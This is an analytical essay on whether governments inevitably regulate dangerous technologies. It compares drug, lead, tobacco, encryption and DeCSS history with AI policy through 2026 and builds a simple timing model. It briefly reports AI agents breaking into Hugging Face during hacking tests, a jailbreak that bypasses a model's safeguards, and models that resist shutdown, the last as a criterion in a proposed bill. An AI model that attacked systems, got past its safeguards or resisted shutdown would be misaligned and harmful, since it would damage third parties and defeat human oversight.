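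Most of the harm from thalidomide had happened abroad. The 1938 law, which Congress had passed after an earlier disaster, helped to limit the harm in the United States by requiring companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were too thin. Even so, the American applicant had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors for trials, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 American births to the drug. The case also shows that a country can adopt strict rules in response to harm elsewhere, before it suffers serious harm itself.

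Again, a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings in 1959, mainly about drug prices and misleading advertising. He later said that his bill was losing momentum until he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed it unanimously that October, with new provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. Critics complained that the rules raised prices and held back useful medicines. The law fits the middle form of the inevitability claim because it stopped companies from selling products they would otherwise have sold.

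The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 became law almost exactly a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress spent that year arguing over who should control the technology and hardly debated whether it should be controlled at all. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress rejected a first bill, which the army had helped draft, because it gave the military too much power. Senator Brien McMahon's replacement bill put a civilian commission in charge. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the commission took over the government monopoly on atomic research and development that the army had held during the war.

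Because of that monopoly, no company had to give up a profitable product, so the case is weaker evidence than its speed suggests. The law also did little to reduce the danger of the weapons. The United States was testing new designs by 1948, the Soviet Union exploded its first device in 1949, and an American plan for international control failed for lack of Soviet support. The Act settled who could build bombs in the United States, which is closer to the state project that Aschenbrenner expects than to the safety tests that Barnett predicts.

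### Leaded petrol and cigarettes

Companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. Two years later, workers handling it began to suffer convulsions and delirium. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) counts five deaths at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the total among refinery workers at 17 or more. Production paused briefly.

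Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised the danger. The next month he told a federal hearing that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise the poisoning in someone who had inhaled the lead. Leaded petrol was nearly universal by 1950, as Henderson had predicted, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018). Some people therefore saw the danger in advance, as Barnett expects, but their warnings did not change national policy for almost half a century.

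In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the first federal health-based limit on lead in gasoline as government officials, describe how the industry had prevented one for fifty years. They write that it blamed poisoned workers for careless habits, paid for most of the research and restricted what scientists could publish. After the two men joined the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and industry representatives tried to discredit Bridbord with the head of the agency. Companies also warned that a limit would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but in the end one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

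The EPA issued its rule limiting lead in gasoline in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order forcing it to decide. The rule capped lead at an average of 1.7 grams per gallon from July 1975, with the cap due to fall in steps to 0.6 grams in July 1978 (EPA 1973). An appeals court struck the rule down, then agreed to rehear the case (ELR, *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*), and upheld the rule in 1976. A complete US ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Algeria became the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) cites an estimate that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

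In one respect, 49 years overstates the delay. The deaths of 1924 proved that the concentrated additive could kill workers, but not that exhaust fumes harmed children. Mielke points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to study its wider effects. Even in the early 1970s, many public health experts thought that old paint was the real problem. But the industry funded most of the research, so it bears some responsibility for the missing proof. Health evidence alone might not have been enough even then. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants.

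The evidence against cigarettes was better and the first rule came sooner, but that rule was weak. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954, tobacco companies placed an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the link and promised more research. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, confirmed the danger in 1964. The next year, Congress required packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and stopped the states from requiring anything stronger on the packet. The FDA gained the power to regulate cigarettes themselves only in 2009. Tobacco regulation therefore took 15 years under the weak form of the inevitability claim, which counts any rule, but 59 years is the fairer figure for the middle form, which requires rules that can change or hold back the product.

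### Social media and gain-of-function research

In 2021, a former Facebook employee leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does overall, because many things affect teenagers' mental health and the effects of the platforms vary between users. The US Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed only narrower measures, such as a law that makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. Some other countries have regulated social media more strictly than the United States. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and since December 2025 Australia has required the largest platforms to keep out children under 16.

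The history of gain-of-function research before COVID-19 is more encouraging than Soares implied when he used it to argue that a warning shot would achieve little. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which alarmed many scientists. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It did so without waiting for an outbreak, but the pause applied only to federal money, officials exempted some projects, and the government replaced it with case-by-case review in December 2017.

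COVID-19 killed millions of people, and many suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. Its origin is still unsettled, so the pandemic did not provide clear evidence that gain-of-function research had caused harm. Soares was right in 2022 that no national ban had followed. In 2023, Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. In May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready. This tightened the federal rules, but again mainly through funding.

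### Why some cases moved faster

In the three fast cases, the victims were visible and the harm had an obvious cause. In one, a child with a sore throat took a medicine and died within weeks. Leaded petrol, by contrast, damaged children's brains over years, and the same children might also have swallowed lead paint, which made the cause harder to identify. Smokers usually fall ill decades after they start, and many never do.

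How quickly a technology is regulated seems to depend more on organised opposition than on the number of producers. Congress acted within a year on atomic weapons, which only the government produced, and just as quickly on drugs, which many companies made. Regulating tetraethyl lead took longest, though only a few companies made it. Rules are easier to enforce when there are few producers, but those producers can also coordinate their lobbying and research more easily. Opposition is strongest when the harm is uncertain enough for companies to dispute, as it was with lead and tobacco.

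Officials also acted faster when they had a proposal ready. Both drug bills existed before the disasters that led Congress to pass them. Bridbord and Hanson doubt that the federal government could have regulated lead in petrol before 1970, because no agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. This fits the theory that a crisis mainly helps proposals that already exist.

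AI could end up in either group. If investigators traced a deadly attack to one model, the case would resemble sulfanilamide, and legislators would know whom to blame. If AI gradually weakened people's judgement or helped many criminals a little, the case would be more like leaded petrol. Regulators could easily find the leading developers because there are few of them, but those developers are rich enough to fight regulation for a long time.

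Seven cases picked for their outcomes cannot show how often dangerous technologies escape regulation. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly assert that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Even if every such law did, most disasters might still produce no law. If a hundred disasters led to ten laws, a historian who started with the laws would find a disaster behind each one but miss the other ninety. Unregulated hazards are also easier to forget, because regulation creates institutions that preserve a hazard's history. The FDA, for example, publishes histories of sulfanilamide and thalidomide. People can also forget failed attempts at regulation. Several American cities and states banned leaded petrol in the 1920s, but when Chicago did so in 1984, the New York Times called its ban the first of its kind, even though the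 paper had covered the earlier ones.

### A simple model of timing

The strong form of the inevitability claim is about a race between rules and harm, and a small model shows what decides it. Suppose that events which would prompt regulation arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year. Serious harm arrives independently at a rate of *h* a year. After a trigger, rules take *d* years to bite, which includes the time to draft and pass a law and any phase-in period of the kind the EU AI Act has. The chance that the rules bite before the first serious harm is then

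exp(−*hd*) × *r* / (*r* + *h*).

The fraction *r*/(*r* + *h*) is the chance that a trigger comes before any serious harm. The term exp(−*hd*) is the chance that no serious harm then occurs before the rules take effect.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate for AI. Let *r* be 0.5, or one trigger every two years on average, and let *h* be 0.2, or one serious harm every five years on average. Rules that took effect at once would come before a serious harm 71 per cent of the time. That would fall to about 48 per cent with a two-year delay, and to 26 per cent with a delay of five years, the time the drug bill spent in Congress.

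Shortening the delay can help as much as having triggers come sooner. With these numbers, doubling the rate of triggers raises the chance from 48 to 56 per cent, while cutting the delay from two years to one raises it to 58 per cent. Even if a trigger came immediately, a two-year delay would limit the chance to 67 per cent. In this model, drafting laws and setting up agencies before anyone is ready to use them therefore helps, because it shortens the delay.

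Its most doubtful assumption is that triggers and harms are separate. If the harm is itself the trigger, as it was with sulfanilamide, the first harm always precedes the rule, however fast the government moves. The government can then at best prevent a second harm, and at the illustrative rate there is a 33 per cent chance that one would occur during a two-year delay. Rules can come first only if something milder prompts them, such as a near miss, an alarming test result or a disaster in another country.

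The model also keeps *h* constant, which suits drugs better than AI. Elixir Sulfanilamide was as poisonous in June 1938 as it had been in October 1937. But suppose some measure of AI capability, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, doubles every four months. Over a two-year delay it would double six times, so if AI systems could complete one-hour tasks when legislators became alarmed, they could complete 64-hour tasks when the law took effect. Even in the eight and a half months between the first reports of sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 law, the measure would more than quadruple. The danger might grow more slowly than the measure, or jump suddenly at some level of skill. But if *h* rises with capability, the later part of a delay is more dangerous than the earlier part.

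## What have governments done as AI became more capable?

According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), people in 2024 still knew AI mainly as a tool for looking things up and generating images. By December 2026, frontier models could solve complex problems in many steps without help, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. If Barnett was right, rules should have tightened over the same period. They did in Europe, China and several American states. The US federal government loosened its rules in 2025, forced two models off the market for 18 days in June 2026, and still had no law on frontier models in early December.

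### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements, and a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model that could do either job did not fit this scheme. After ChatGPT made the gap obvious, the European Parliament and the member states worked on rules for general-purpose models too. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead, after lobbying by European developers such as Mistral. The final Act kept binding rules for these models and entered into force in August 2024.

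The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must assess the risks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

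The EU therefore took five years and three months to get from a proposal to enforceable rules for frontier models, about as long as the American drug bill of 1933 took to become law. The process would probably have taken longer without the 2021 draft, because legislators could add general-purpose models to a bill they were already considering. By December 2026 the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether it will ever use them to stop a release.

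### China

China acted sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser list its rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on deepfakes and other synthetic media from 2022, and on generative AI from 2023. The generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Before offering such a service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its products must display their filing numbers. Companies had completed filings for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a company that breaks the rules.

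China's review before release is binding, and the US federal government has no general rule requiring one. But much of the review concerns political content, and the 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a developer could obey every rule and still run a dangerous system on its own machines.

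Graylin and Rosenwasser use China's record to counter the argument that the United States cannot regulate AI because China will not. The record shows that China does have rules, and 700 filings suggest that review before release need not stop an industry from growing. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would slow its developers for safety, since a government can censor chatbots strictly while racing to build more capable ones.

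### American states

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and its annual independent audits of developers' compliance begin in 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

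Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks it or lies about it. A company with an undemanding framework can comply easily. The law also gives officials no power to keep a model off the market, so a developer that reports its risks honestly may still release the model.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a single national policy on AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress could also override state laws.

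### Two presidents and their orders

President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of the largest models, among other things, to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days after that, he signed another order to remove what he considered "barriers to American AI innovation" (Counsel Stack).

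Barnett had cited Biden's order as evidence for his view. Its revocation counts against his expectation that rules would keep getting stricter, since models had become more capable in the meantime. But a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, so the order was easier to undo than a law, which both chambers of Congress must normally vote to repeal.

Trump later partly reversed course. He planned to sign a new order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a version on 2 June. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the earlier draft as broader, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two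 versions nearly identical.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as signed and published in the Federal Register, directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The head of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the text states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

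Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, and points to the institutions the order sets up. Trump had promised to cut rules for AI, but less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, he was building the means to test it. That supports Barnett's view that rising capabilities make officials pay attention.

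### The order to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market without using the voluntary framework. According to an industry guide by Digital Applied (2026), the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence. The letter came three days after the models launched and barred access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

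Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which made the decision hard for outsiders to judge.

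The department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners that the government approved. Altman said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

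The episode shows that the US government can act quickly. Officials withdrew a commercial product within hours, without needing a new law. But they acted under no published safety standard, so developers could not know in advance what would make the next model unacceptable, and a second letter reversed the first. The decision was binding but covered only one company, so it was much less than a general rule.

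### The White House Accord

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI threatened human survival, and Amodei said the industry must slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Musk added his support. Trump called the danger a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought companies could regulate themselves and did not need the government to slow them down, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said he and Trump were summoning the industry's leaders to the White House.

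On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it imposed no obligations on companies. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.

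Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to dates for their commitments. They are to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. No law punishes a company that misses these dates. But Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, and this could affect whether a court finds a developer negligent.

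### Congress before and after the midterms

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but none was close to a vote. Senator Mark Warner explained the inaction by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," as quoted in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026).

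The midterm elections on 3 November gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the figure combines the two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, some of the 56 per cent may have cared more about electricity bills than about rogue AI. In a September poll about AI itself, 64 per cent of Americans said that it was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press.

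The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will have several detailed proposals to choose from.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, at first with Obernolte | Incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
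| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | A working means of shutting a model down | The Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophes |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding safety standards | The Commerce Secretary |

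The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it may be to keep the support of both parties. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte championed a version that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan then revised it so that stronger state laws would remain in force. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

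The proposed superintelligence ban has a definition problem. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The ban could cover existing systems if meeting any one of these criteria were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, a developer could argue for a long time that its model fell short of one.

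Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the serious frontier bills. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. It has a Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it by July 2027, those parts would not apply until January 2029. If serious harms occur once every five years on average, the illustrative rate in the timing model, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one during an 18-month wait.

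Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. A narrower bill that Trump accepted would be much easier to pass. In early December 2026 there was no consensus on what such a bill should contain, and the United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

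### How well has the inevitability claim done?

The weak form of the inevitability claim, that some regulation will come, is true even without a US federal law, because regulation by any government counts.

The middle form requires rules strict enough to make a developer test, change or hold back a model. EU law now meets that standard on paper, because developers must test the riskiest models and the Commission can have a model recalled. China meets it in practice, although its reviews are better suited to controlling what a chatbot says than to finding hidden dangers. In the United States, the state laws mostly require disclosure, and the June letter held back two models without creating a standard for the others. The middle form has therefore succeeded abroad but remains unproven for the US federal government, which has the most direct authority over many of the leading developers. Barnett's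 forecast of American rules on deception by 2035 could still come true.

Some AI measures with other aims did advance in Congress. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covers, among other things, what data centres cost ordinary electricity customers. The House leaders of both parties also supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. This fits the earlier observation that rivalry between states encourages regulation, but not necessarily safety tests.

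Whether the strong form has failed depends on what counts as serious harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. If such a break-in counts, strict rules came too late in the United States, and the EU's enforcement powers came about three weeks too late. If only something like mass deaths counts, the strong form could still prove true. The attack would then be the kind of milder trigger that gives legislators time to pass rules before a disaster, provided they use that time.

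### Did the lobbying over SB 1047 matter?

California offers the best-documented evidence on whether governments would have done the same "whatever any one developer does". In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did investors and several members of Congress.

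Anthropic instead asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to narrow the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. They did both within weeks, and the company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by the same legislator, Scott Wiener.

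The veto delayed California's regulation of frontier developers by about a year and changed its form considerably. SB 53 has no mandatory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. It is fairly certain that Anthropic influenced the amendments, since it had requested them in writing and they followed quickly. It is plausible but less certain that lobbying caused the veto, because Newsom gave his own reasons and had also heard from prominent politicians in his party. The bill had so many opponents that it would probably have failed even if any one company had stayed silent.

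Voters elected Wiener to Congress in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, he now proposes independently verified federal safety standards, with fines for violations. An idea that companies helped defeat in one place can therefore return in another, though several more generations of models may have appeared by then.

The postponed order of May 2026 is a smaller example of the same influence. Mitchell reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology industry leaders. At the least, this delayed the order by 12 days. It is harder to say whether it also weakened the order, because there is disagreement over how much the two drafts differed.

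### Did the attack on Hugging Face matter?

The attack was sudden and visible enough to count as a focusing event, and it gave politicians a concrete example. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed "lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The senators did not name Hugging Face, but their description fits the attack.

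The senators wanted a vote on their bill to test advanced AI, which they had introduced about a year earlier. Like the American drug laws, the bill was proposed before the shock. The attack may also have shaped newer bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Congress to focus on cybersecurity because of recent breaches by AI agents, and lists bills that would let victims sue the companies that build or operate such agents.

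Still, no federal law had resulted by December. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the attack from that of the employees' warnings, the executives' appeals and the election. Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees spoke out, two months after the attack. The attack probably drew attention to AI agents, but it is much less certain that it brought a binding rule closer. If OpenAI had been more careful, legislators might not have had this example, but the capability behind it would still have existed.

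### Did Anthropic's call for binding tests matter?

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei endorsed mandatory FDA-style testing before release, with a government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position. They add that the administration used "exactly that authority" against Anthropic days later. The resemblance is limited, because Amodei wanted a testing regime and the Commerce Department relied on export law. Anthropic complained that the order did not follow the transparent and fair statutory process the company had called for.

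There is little evidence that the essay caused the order. The government cited a jailbreak, and Amazon's report explains the timing better than the essay. Anthropic's warnings may have made officials more willing to believe its models were dangerous, but nobody has shown this. The essay may also have given the idea of a power to block releases more credibility in Congress. All three frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues compare include such a power, but the idea was circulating long before Amodei endorsed it.

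The White House Accord is better evidence of the limits of companies' influence. Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown in September. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation in this way. Within three weeks, all three executives had signed a voluntary agreement with a president who encouraged self-policing. Their appeals probably hastened the Accord, since Johnson announced the White House meeting in response to the alarm, but did not lead to a binding rule. Companies have so far found it easier to delay or soften a rule than to get one adopted. This fits Kokotajlo's fear that corporations are powerful enough to prevent a pause, though here some of them asked to slow down and the president refused.

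Anthropic's Mythos model may have influenced policy more than the company's statements did. Gold writes that Mythos shocked cybersecurity experts and that Anthropic at first released it only to key partners. The June framework also concentrates on hacking ability and gives trusted partners early access. The similarity suggests that Anthropic's choices influenced the framework, although officials worried about cyberattacks could have arrived at the same design independently.

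However, within weeks of acting against Anthropic, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of that model's own advanced capabilities. Had Anthropic never built Mythos, officials would probably have faced a similar decision about OpenAI soon afterwards. They might have decided it differently, though, because by the time they made the request to OpenAI, the Anthropic case had shown them that a letter was enough.

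## What happened when governments and firms tried to ban published software?

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic worked within hours because only the company and its hosts held the weights. In the six cases below, governments and firms tried to ban software that the public had already downloaded. These bans rarely reduced availability (how easily a determined person can get a working copy) for long, but several reduced use (how many people run the software and how often).

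### Encryption

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, but copies reached other countries almost at once over the internet. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

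Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, ran into the same rules when he asked whether he could publish an encryption method he had developed as a doctoral student. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department demanded a licence for all three versions of the method: an academic paper, the program itself and a set of instructions in English. The department exempted the paper only after he sued.

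President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but under the new rules, putting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The exemptions for software that was already public or available from foreign suppliers did not cover encryption. Exporting the code on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting it in print did not. Supporters of the encryption program PGP used this gap to export its code as books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

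In May 1999, two of three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another, so the government could not require a publishing licence that officials could refuse on vague national security grounds. EFF, a digital rights group that backed Bernstein, summarises the decision as a ruling that source code is protected speech. But the court withdrew the opinion later that year when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department began letting people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

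The export rules failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But the rules had a large effect on what people used. Anyone abroad could get PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser. Netscape, a leading browser maker, offered Americans encryption with 128-bit keys and gave most foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle computers. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules loosened, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

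### DeCSS

Film studios encrypt DVDs with a system called CSS and license the keys only to makers of approved players. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that unlocks a disc and copies the film to a computer. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the law that Barnett criticised, also bans offering the public tools designed mainly to bypass digital locks, regardless of motive.

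Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS online with an article about it. According to the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), his website was one of hundreds offering it, and some ignored the film studios' demands to remove it. Eight studios sued Corley in January 2000. When a judge ordered him to take the program down, he obeyed but kept linking to other copies, which he called "electronic civil disobedience", and urged more websites to post it. The judge then banned the links too. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem, and two programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote their own DVD-unlocking program in only 472 characters.

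The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. It agreed that code can be speech but compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, which a government may restrict because of what it opens. Such a restriction must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The ruling is compatible with *Bernstein*, where the judges objected to officials' almost unlimited discretion over licences. The DMCA gave officials no such discretion, because Congress had defined the forbidden technology in the law.

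The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, knew that DeCSS was already widely available. He reasoned that a publisher of pirated books needs a printing press, which the copyright holder can trace and shut down, whereas everyone who receives DeCSS can pass on perfect copies. He saw this as a reason to act against people who distributed the program, even if they had not yet copied a film. He also hoped the ruling would deter others.

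The order removed DeCSS from one website but had little effect on its availability. Nobody has good figures on its use, and even at trial there was only indirect evidence that it had led to piracy. The law did limit what companies could sell. American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software in 2004 and RealNetworks from selling a similar product in 2009. People could still find free DVD-copying programs online, but they were unlikely to come across one in a shop.

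### File sharing

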